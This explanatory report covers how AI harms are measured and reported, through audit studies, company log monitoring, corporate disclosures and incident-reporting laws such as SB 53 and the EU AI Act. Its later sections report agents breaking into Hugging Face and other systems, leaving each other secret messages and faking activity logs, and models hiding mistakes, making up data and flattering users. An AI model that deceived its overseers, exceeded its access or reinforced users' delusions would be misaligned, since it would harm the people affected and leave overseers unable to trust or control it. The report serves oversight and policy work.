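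Jiafu An and colleagues used this approach in a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, having several widely used language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimate that these biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

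If a résumé-screening model lowered a disadvantaged group's job-offer rate by 2 percentage points, 1,000 applications from that group would lead to 20 fewer offers. No applicant could tell from a rejection whether they were among the 20. An auditor can detect such a small gap because they can run as many résumés through the model as they want.

This kind of audit tests only the model, so it doesn't show how many employers rely on the scores, how often recruiters overrule them, or how many people missed out on a job because of them. It can also miss discrimination through details other than the name, such as a postcode or a gap in employment. The models in the study are now out of date, so auditors would have to repeat the test on new ones.

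### Repeated surveys of workers

When AI spreads through a whole occupation, researchers can ask workers the same questions every year and compare the answers with official records. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, in late 2023 and again in 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and the researchers linked the answers to records of pay and hours. In a 2025 paper, they reported no significant effect on pay or hours, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

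An average can hide serious losses. If one worker in ten lost 10% of their pay and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by only 1%. A survey of people in work also misses those nobody hired. Later in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from US payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% in relative terms. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different countries and groups of workers. Both describe the effects of much weaker models than those now in use.

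Surveys about harms that official records don't cover depend on what people notice about themselves. Workers can report that they use a chatbot every day, but they may be poor judges of whether their writing without it has become worse.

### When a lack of reports means a lack of harm

Some supposed harms may go unreported because they are tiny or don't exist. The Danish study makes this a serious possibility, because it found no detectable average effect on pay during a period when the press was full of warnings about AI and jobs.

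A lack of news reports is only weak evidence that a diffuse harm doesn't exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain harm exists. A year without reports should lower that probability to about 5% if the harm is a kind of fatal crash that the press would miss only 5% of the time, but only to 49.5% if it is a diffuse harm that the press would miss 98% of the time.

A study that looks for the harm and finds nothing is better evidence, if it is large enough. In the depression example, suppose each group had 5,000 people instead of 58,000. Even if both groups had exactly the same rate of depression, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.2 percentage points below zero to 1.2 above. Among 10 million users, the study could not rule out nearly 120,000 extra cases.

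To show that a harm is negligible, researchers need a confidence interval that excludes every harm large enough to matter. The Danish study does this for average pay, if a change of under 1% is unimportant. The trial at 19 universities does it for learning in the classes it covered, because its interval of 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations includes only benefits. Neither study rules out harm to a minority of workers or students.

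Researchers could measure the under-reporting of AI harms by searching for cases themselves, as the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed did for drugs. If interviewers assessed 5,000 chatbot users and found almost no dependence, its rarity would explain the shortage of reports. If they found 300 cases and none were in the databases, the shortage would reflect a failure in reporting. The interviewers would still need a comparison group to show that the chatbot had caused the dependence.

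Studies also have a selection problem, because striking results are easier to publish and to turn into headlines than null results. Jing Liu, who worked on both the Maryland and Arizona studies, told Barshay that he wanted them released together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. Registering the analysis in advance, as the researchers in the 19-university trial did, makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a dramatic finding.

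Careful studies also take time. The Maryland tutor ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By the time the results appeared in October 2026, students could use far more capable models. Companies can track changes in use much faster through their own logs, but those logs don't normally include students' grades.

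## Monitoring by the companies that run AI systems

Usage logs, a company's records of conversations and actions involving its own AI systems, contain nearly everything that users type, including private exchanges that no reporter would hear about. They also include the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so the company can calculate how often failures occur. And they keep recording a type of failure even after it has become familiar.

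The best-known figure from such logs is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues based their national estimate on it. Ten months after OpenAI published the figure, MPR News (2026) applied it to 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm for all of 2025. The two numbers measure different things, because the chatbot probably did most of those users no harm. But no newspaper could have found out how common such conversations were.

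### How OpenAI arrived at 0.15%

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. One of the first warnings came in March 2025, when users emailed the chief executive, Sam Altman, about their incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The Californian parents' claim that OpenAI's software had flagged their son's messages is consistent with this report if the software scored messages automatically and nobody reviewed the results.

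After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, its safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the analysis found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The suicide figure appeared in the same company post and presumably came from the same analysis.

OpenAI's staff decided what to count by writing "taxonomies", detailed guides to sensitive conversations, and had outside mental-health experts review the definitions. OpenAI called the result an initial analysis and warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour changed. The post gives no sample size, margin of error or error rate for the system that flagged the conversations.

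The 0.15% figure describes the users, and would be the same if ChatGPT had answered every one of them perfectly. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had cut undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not publish how often such responses occurred before or after the changes. The reduction could be from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.35 million users had one such conversation a week, the first would leave about 95,000 bad conversations a week and the second about 9,500. A later OpenAI post also reports relative gains, including a 39% improvement in safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant in suicide and self-harm cases.

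### Counting rare cases with imperfect software

Software that makes few mistakes can still get a rare event badly wrong. Suppose that 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning, and that a company looks for them with a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. It has a sensitivity of 80%, which means it flags 80% of the real cases, and a specificity of 99.9%, which means it correctly leaves 99.9% of the other users alone. For every million users, the results would be:

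| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Other users | about 1,000 | about 997,500 | 998,500 |
| All users | about 2,200 | about 997,800 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.22% of users, and only about 55% of those flags are correct. It wrongly flags only one unaffected user in a thousand, but unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 600 to one. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease.

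A company that knows both error rates can work back to the true share. The flagged share is the sum of the correct flags, *sensitivity × true share*, and the false alarms, *(1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)*. Rearranging this gives:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In the example, (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) comes to 0.0015, or 0.15%.

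OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its figure this way. If 0.15% was the raw flagged share, the true share depends heavily on the specificity. The table assumes a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True share | Among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 1.6 million |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1.1 million |
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 560,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | none |

In the last row, false alarms account for every flag. Sensitivity matters less than specificity. With a specificity of 99.99%, the true share is 0.23% if sensitivity is 60% and 0.15% if it is 95%.

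Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged if the classifier checks each conversation separately. With one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, someone who has 20 conversations a week has a 0.2% chance of a wrong flag that week, which is higher than the share OpenAI published.

False alarms also make changes look smaller. If the true share of users halved from 0.15% to 0.075%, the share flagged by the classifier in the first example would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.22% to 0.16%.

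People have to read conversations to measure the error rates. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen flags would give the proportion of correct flags to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to find, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users in the example would include only about three of them. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They were judging answers rather than users' distress, but their disagreement suggests that human labels are imperfect too.

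### Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, has published more about its method. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations without staff having to read them:

1. A language model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and has instructions to leave out private information.
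2. Software groups similar conversations into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information.
5. Software arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that staff could not have seen in any single conversation.

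The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual conversations, but it could also hide a new and rare harm. Two or three cases of the birth defects caused by thalidomide were enough to alarm a doctor, and step 2 would discard a cluster that small. The privacy protection may also be incomplete. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study a diffuse harm that newspapers would struggle to report. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In some severe cases, Claude assured users that they really were the targets of surveillance and organised stalking. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges, and they appeared to send them unchanged.

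The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed those with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. When it rated the risk moderate or severe, it also looked for evidence that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message Claude had written.

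| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Evidence that this view had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Evidence of actions against the user's values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first row would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

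Complaints would have been a poor way to find conversations with a risk of distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average, which suggests that people like being agreed with, at least at the time.

The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If many more programmers started using Claude, its average rate would fall even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

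Sharma and colleagues give narrow margins of error, such as 0.045% to 0.052% for distorted views of reality, but these account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the classifier. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient test that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, those errors alone would produce the entire 0.076%. Showing that false alarms were rarer than one in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 harmless conversations and finding no errors.

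The researchers think the rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because someone who acted on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot about it. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But because these events are so rare, false alarms could outnumber the missed cases.

The study also found that moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, so it could reflect a change in who gave ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

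### What logs miss

Newsworthiness doesn't affect which conversations a company stores, but the company still finds mostly what it decides to look for in its logs. While OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and influence operations, users were having crises that the Times later uncovered. Its reporters found nearly 50 cases, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died.

Clio partly addresses this, because analysts don't have to choose the clusters in advance. OpenAI has described AI judges that diagnose problems across millions of conversations, including problems that users didn't seem to notice. These tools widen the search, but a judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging, and company staff still decide which findings to pursue.

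Each company also sees only conversations with its own product, so no company sees everything that a person tells several chatbots. The companies' figures are difficult to combine because OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, and the two use different definitions. Tamkin and colleagues also left out business customers, including developers who build their own apps on Claude, though problems can arise in such apps. Replika, a companion app, once ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users described their dependence on Replika in public social media forums.

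Companies mostly cannot see what happens offline. A log may show that a conversation about suicide stopped at two in the morning, but not whether the person went to sleep, called a friend or died. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors found fewer growths in examinations done without the AI software, so the software's logs would not have recorded the problem. Harms that develop slowly are even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not follow one user's growing dependence over several months, even if Anthropic had all the conversations.

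Nobody has a central log of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer may know how many people downloaded a model, but not what they did with it. If stricter monitoring drives some users from commercial chatbots to these models, the companies that run the chatbots will record less harm even though the total has not fallen.

Staff time also limits monitoring. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company's systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account.

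A backlog of flagged users is almost inevitable. If the classifier in the first example ran on 900 million weekly users, it would flag about 2 million of them every week. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take around 4,100 full-time staff, who would spend 45% of their time on false alarms. A small team has to concentrate on the most urgent cases, so it will favour acute danger over slow harm, as editors do, though for better reasons.

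### What companies choose to disclose

A company can also find a problem and keep it to itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out when the company would make such findings public. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by OpenAI's models in the previous six months. According to SEJ's *OpenAI Discloses Six New Incidents of ‘Concerning’ A.I. Behavior* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article, models had hidden mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission.

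Reporters would have had little chance of discovering most of this themselves. But OpenAI decided how many reports to publish, so the total of six doesn't measure how often problems occur. If it published twelve in the next half-year, its models might have become worse, its detection might have improved, or its lawyers might have allowed it to publish more.

Disclosure also leads to press coverage. Axios covered OpenAI's reports on the day they came out in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), and ABC News followed within hours with *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Incident databases can then pick up the articles, so a company that reports its own failures may appear more dangerous in those databases than a competitor that doesn't. This gives both companies a reason not to disclose.

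Companies listed on US stock exchanges have less choice about what they disclose, at least in principle. They must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Two 2026 studies checked whether AI incidents appear in these companies' filings.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared each of their 1,901 incidents with what the company involved told investors before and after it. In half the cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk. Company filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the information people rely on. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had already disclosed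 that its driver-assistance features might be involved in accidents.

This test is generous because a general warning counts even if the company never mentions the incident. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, which means companies are describing more risks rather than admitting to more failures. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning with details of what happened.

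In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) linked 307 AIID incidents to 21 listed companies and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident for mentions of it. Only four incidents (1.3%) were specifically disclosed. For another three, the filings mentioned a related legal consequence without identifying the incident. Financial loss seems to have mattered more than injury in whether companies disclosed an incident. The disclosed cases included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi firm Cruise, while 40 of the 42 most severe incidents had neither kind of disclosure.

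Chincholikar and Chawla stress that this doesn't mean the companies broke the law, because an incident that is terrible for its victims can be trivial for a large company's investors. Because both studies begin with incidents from databases built on news, they can show that filings add very little to the press record, but not how many incidents are missing from both. Neither sample includes OpenAI, because it was not publicly traded, though Allmendinger and colleagues link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

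### Privacy, secrecy and outside access

Companies have reasons for keeping their logs closed. Tamkin and colleagues list the sensitive personal and business information that users share, the distress that human reviewers can suffer, and the risk of revealing a company's customer base to competitors. A detailed account of how a company detects misuse would also help people avoid detection.

Having people read users' conversations raises serious privacy concerns. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI therefore faces criticism both for having too few people read conversations when users are in danger and for having people read them at all.

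Companies can protect users' privacy by withholding conversations while still publishing aggregate figures. A classifier's sensitivity, or the share of suicidal users who received a bad answer, reveals nothing about any individual. The main reasons to keep such figures secret are that publishing them could help competitors or embarrass the company.

Outside researchers could check such figures by running their own classifiers on the company's computers and taking away only the totals, so that nobody's data leaves the company. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour after the July 2026 intrusion, but outsiders can do such work only if the company invites them. It is simpler for a company to publish its method. Sharma and colleagues released the full instructions they gave to Claude, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own users, though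 it would still have to measure its own error rates.

A fixed publication schedule would stop companies from waiting for a flattering result. A schedule alone isn't enough, since securities filings appear every quarter and still leave out nearly every incident. Companies would also have to commit in advance to what they will count. A company that improved its classifier would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, or nobody could tell a change in the harm from a change in the software.

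Some proposals would instead change what companies must disclose to investors. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the US securities regulator define material AI incidents, as it did for cyberattacks in 2023. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers. Companies would then probably report more system failures in their filings, but few harms to people who aren't customers. Allmendinger and colleagues favour requiring companies to disclose harm to the public even when it costs them nothing, or having authorities fine them for it, so that it does cost them money.

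*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes requiring companies and other organisations involved with AI to report certain incidents to an independent body. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database to which companies could report incidents, much as the US already tracks aviation incidents and medical device failures.

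## Mandatory reporting to regulators

Several governments now require companies to report some AI failures. These requirements can reveal events that no reporter has heard of and no investor would care about. But they cover only the kinds of events that lawmakers have specified in advance, which so far include few of the harms that AI causes.

### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Article 73 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets public benefits. The supplier must tell a national authority about a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner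 if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed.

Article 73 would cover many of the harms that newspapers miss, but it has little effect yet and will probably produce few reports until the rules for high-risk systems apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

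California's law is already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
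- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

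New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition from January 2027 but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An Illinois law will do the same. The original New York bill had broader reporting requirements, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, but legislators narrowed them to match California's.

The US federal process began in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response. A White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during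 training and testing. No federal statute clearly requires these reports.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | No routine publication |
| EU, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days at most | No routine publication |
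| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report on AI safety |
| US federal process | Developers of advanced models | Federal officials | "Immediately" | Not yet clear |

California and New York also require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

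### Harms outside the laws

SB 53 counts only the damage from a single incident, so it excludes diffuse harm however large the total. A model that slowly cost ten million people $200 each would do $2 billion of damage without reaching the threshold. The law also excludes the theft of a model if nobody is hurt. It very probably excludes the chatbot suicides too, because it would be hard to argue that the developer had lost control of the chatbot.

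CalMatters (2025) lists other omissions, including environmental damage, disinformation, discrimination, and the scoring systems that governments use to deny services or accuse people of fraud. A scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits would therefore not have produced a report in California.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes a death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of fundamental rights, even if the AI system caused these only indirectly. In principle it could cover a suicide or discrimination by a benefits model. But a company can report only what it knows about, and one that has never compared its model's decisions across postcodes won't know that the model discriminates.

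The federal guidance covers different events. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A jailbreak, in which a person tricks a model into misbehaving, generally doesn't count, and neither does a chatbot that deepens a user's depression while working within its limits.

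A separate California law on companion chatbots comes closer to covering diffuse harm. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will produce a regular count, but it will measure the companies' responses rather than harm, so a company that improved its detection of suicidal users would report a higher number.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

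The July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was the first serious test of these laws. Mission Local reports that on 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The similar break-outs that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

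*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind or on a scale that the attack didn't cause. The fourth covers deceptive models and has several conditions. It excludes tests meant to provoke deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. In July, however, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to establish was that the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

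Stronger evidence of deception emerged 16 days after Snow gave the state's view. On 26 August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a company has to know whether a model deceived it before the duty to report applies, even though finding that out is a large part of what an investigation is for.

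California might not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Hugging Face's own public disclosure contained more than that. New York will require the same four items as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

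OpenAI notified the EU, though it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Fischer and Presta also write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reuters reported on 4 December that formal proceedings were only planned, so the investigation was presumably a preliminary inquiry.

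The EU's notice is only modest evidence that its law works better, because Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself and would have published it anyway. Incidents that victims don't notice are a harder test of the law. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

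### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposed changes to the US state and EU rules in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
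4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth recommendation would have helped Hugging Face, which knew an agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was. The third would address the limits of voluntary inquiries. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to evidence from only 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine OpenAI's response or how well its safeguards had worked.

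All seven recommendations concern the developers of advanced models, and most concern the kind of failure that made headlines in 2026. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that this focus leaves out much of the danger. A threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to what an agent can do with its tools. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

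Matias and Zhang would instead base duties on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can access. They would also extend these duties along the supply chain, because a hospital or software firm that runs an open-weight model may be the only organisation with any record of a failure. Such rules would cover many more harms, but would also burden thousands of organisations that have never had to file this kind of report.

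### How a legal duty distorts the count

Lawmakers often write reporting rules in response to a scandal, so journalists' choice of stories can affect which harms official data cover. California regulated companion chatbots after lawsuits and news stories about teenagers' deaths. The federal definition of a control incident appeared three months after the Hugging Face attack. If regulators start counting control incidents but nobody counts wrongly refused loans, control incidents will seem the bigger problem, and the next law may focus on them too.

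SB 53 has a related flaw. It was written with feared disasters in mind, such as biological weapons and mass-casualty cyberattacks, but the first well-known incident was smaller and stranger than these.

A simple model shows why the same law can produce both too many reports and too few. A company that cared only about money would report an event if:

*p × d × F > c*

Reporting an event saves a company money when the expected fine for staying silent is larger than the cost of reporting. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the event legally qualifies and by the chance that the regulator will otherwise find out about it. California's maximum fine is $1 million. At that fine, if the regulator is sure to find out and a report costs $5,000 in staff time, reporting saves money for any event with more than a 0.5% chance of qualifying. If the report would also invite lawsuits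 that cost $200,000, and the regulator has only a 5% chance of finding out, the expected fine is at most $50,000, so the company would save money by hiding even an event that certainly qualifies.

Most companies have other reasons to obey the law, but a regulator should still expect too many reports of minor events that outsiders can see and too few of serious events that only the company knows about.

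Mandatory reporting can lead organisations to contact regulators about incidents they don't need to report. After EU rules on reporting data breaches took effect in May 2018, the UK's data regulator received about 500 calls a week to its breach line. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner, said that in around a third of these calls, the organisation decided after talking to his staff that it didn't need to report the breach. Drug companies' "precautionary reports" cause a similar problem.

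The second problem is worst for near misses. They leave no victim who might complain, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to report them unless they involve a dangerously deceptive model. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but sharing information about one is voluntary. A candid report would reveal which safeguards failed and what engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure.

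A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents. California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring can go months without reporting one and still comply. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, the company might well have met the deadline, since most of the delay came before discovery.

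A company that looks harder for problems will report more of them. US law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't require them to search for it. The centre received about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data it had gathered to train AI models.

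Amazon said it had set its scans to flag too much rather than too little, which produced many false alarms. The clearinghouse said Amazon's reports lacked the source information that would make them useful to investigators. The surge therefore mostly reflects one company's scans of existing material and is weak evidence of how much abusive material people made with AI. If Amazon sent nine in ten reports in 2025 and hardly any in 2024, reports from everyone else rose by about half, while the overall total rose fifteenfold.

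### Pooling reports from users

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California, though few users could recognise one. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for more ordinary problems. People affected by a particular AI system could report bad experiences at any time. A company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body would pool the reports, look for patterns, and act when one passed a set threshold.

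Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to assess loans, and one group makes up 10% of applicants but files 30% of the complaints. Each member of that group is then about 3.9 times as likely to complain as anyone else:

*(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 3.9*

The group's members may be more willing to complain than others, but if they are at most twice as willing, they must still suffer the problem at nearly twice the rate. Dai and colleagues discuss a similar method, which makes an explicit assumption about how much willingness to report can vary, then tests the pattern repeatedly as complaints arrive while limiting the risk of a false alarm. No applicant would need to prove discrimination, but the bank or regulator would need to know who had applied.

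Pooling reports has worked for vaccines. Doctors first noticed that some people developed heart inflammation (myocarditis) after a Covid-19 vaccine, and later analysis of the pooled US reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. The US consumer finance regulator instead forwards complaints to banks, which must answer each one individually. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them.

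Social media can serve as a crude reporting system. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and so many users posted about it that OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. The flattery was easy to show in a funny screenshot. Users' accounts of partners and relatives falling into delusions over many weeks drew a slower response, perhaps partly because each one read as a personal story. A permanent reporting system would depend less on what spreads online.

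Such a system would still miss harm that users don't notice, and publicity about one product could skew the reports, as it does with drugs. People could also flood the system with false complaints. A company that ran its own system could ignore the results, while an independent system might run out of money, as several volunteer and charity-funded audits have. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

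### Cost, confidentiality and poor data

The cost argument against the existing state laws is weak, because they require only a few sentences about extremely rare events, from companies that can afford to train some of the world's largest models. In California, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that wider rules could limit costs by letting companies report less urgent incidents periodically, or send a simple notice first and the details once they have dealt with the problem.

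Compliance costs would matter more if the reporting duty covered smaller firms. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The paperwork should therefore scale with a system's risk and a company's size, but companies should still have to report serious failures.

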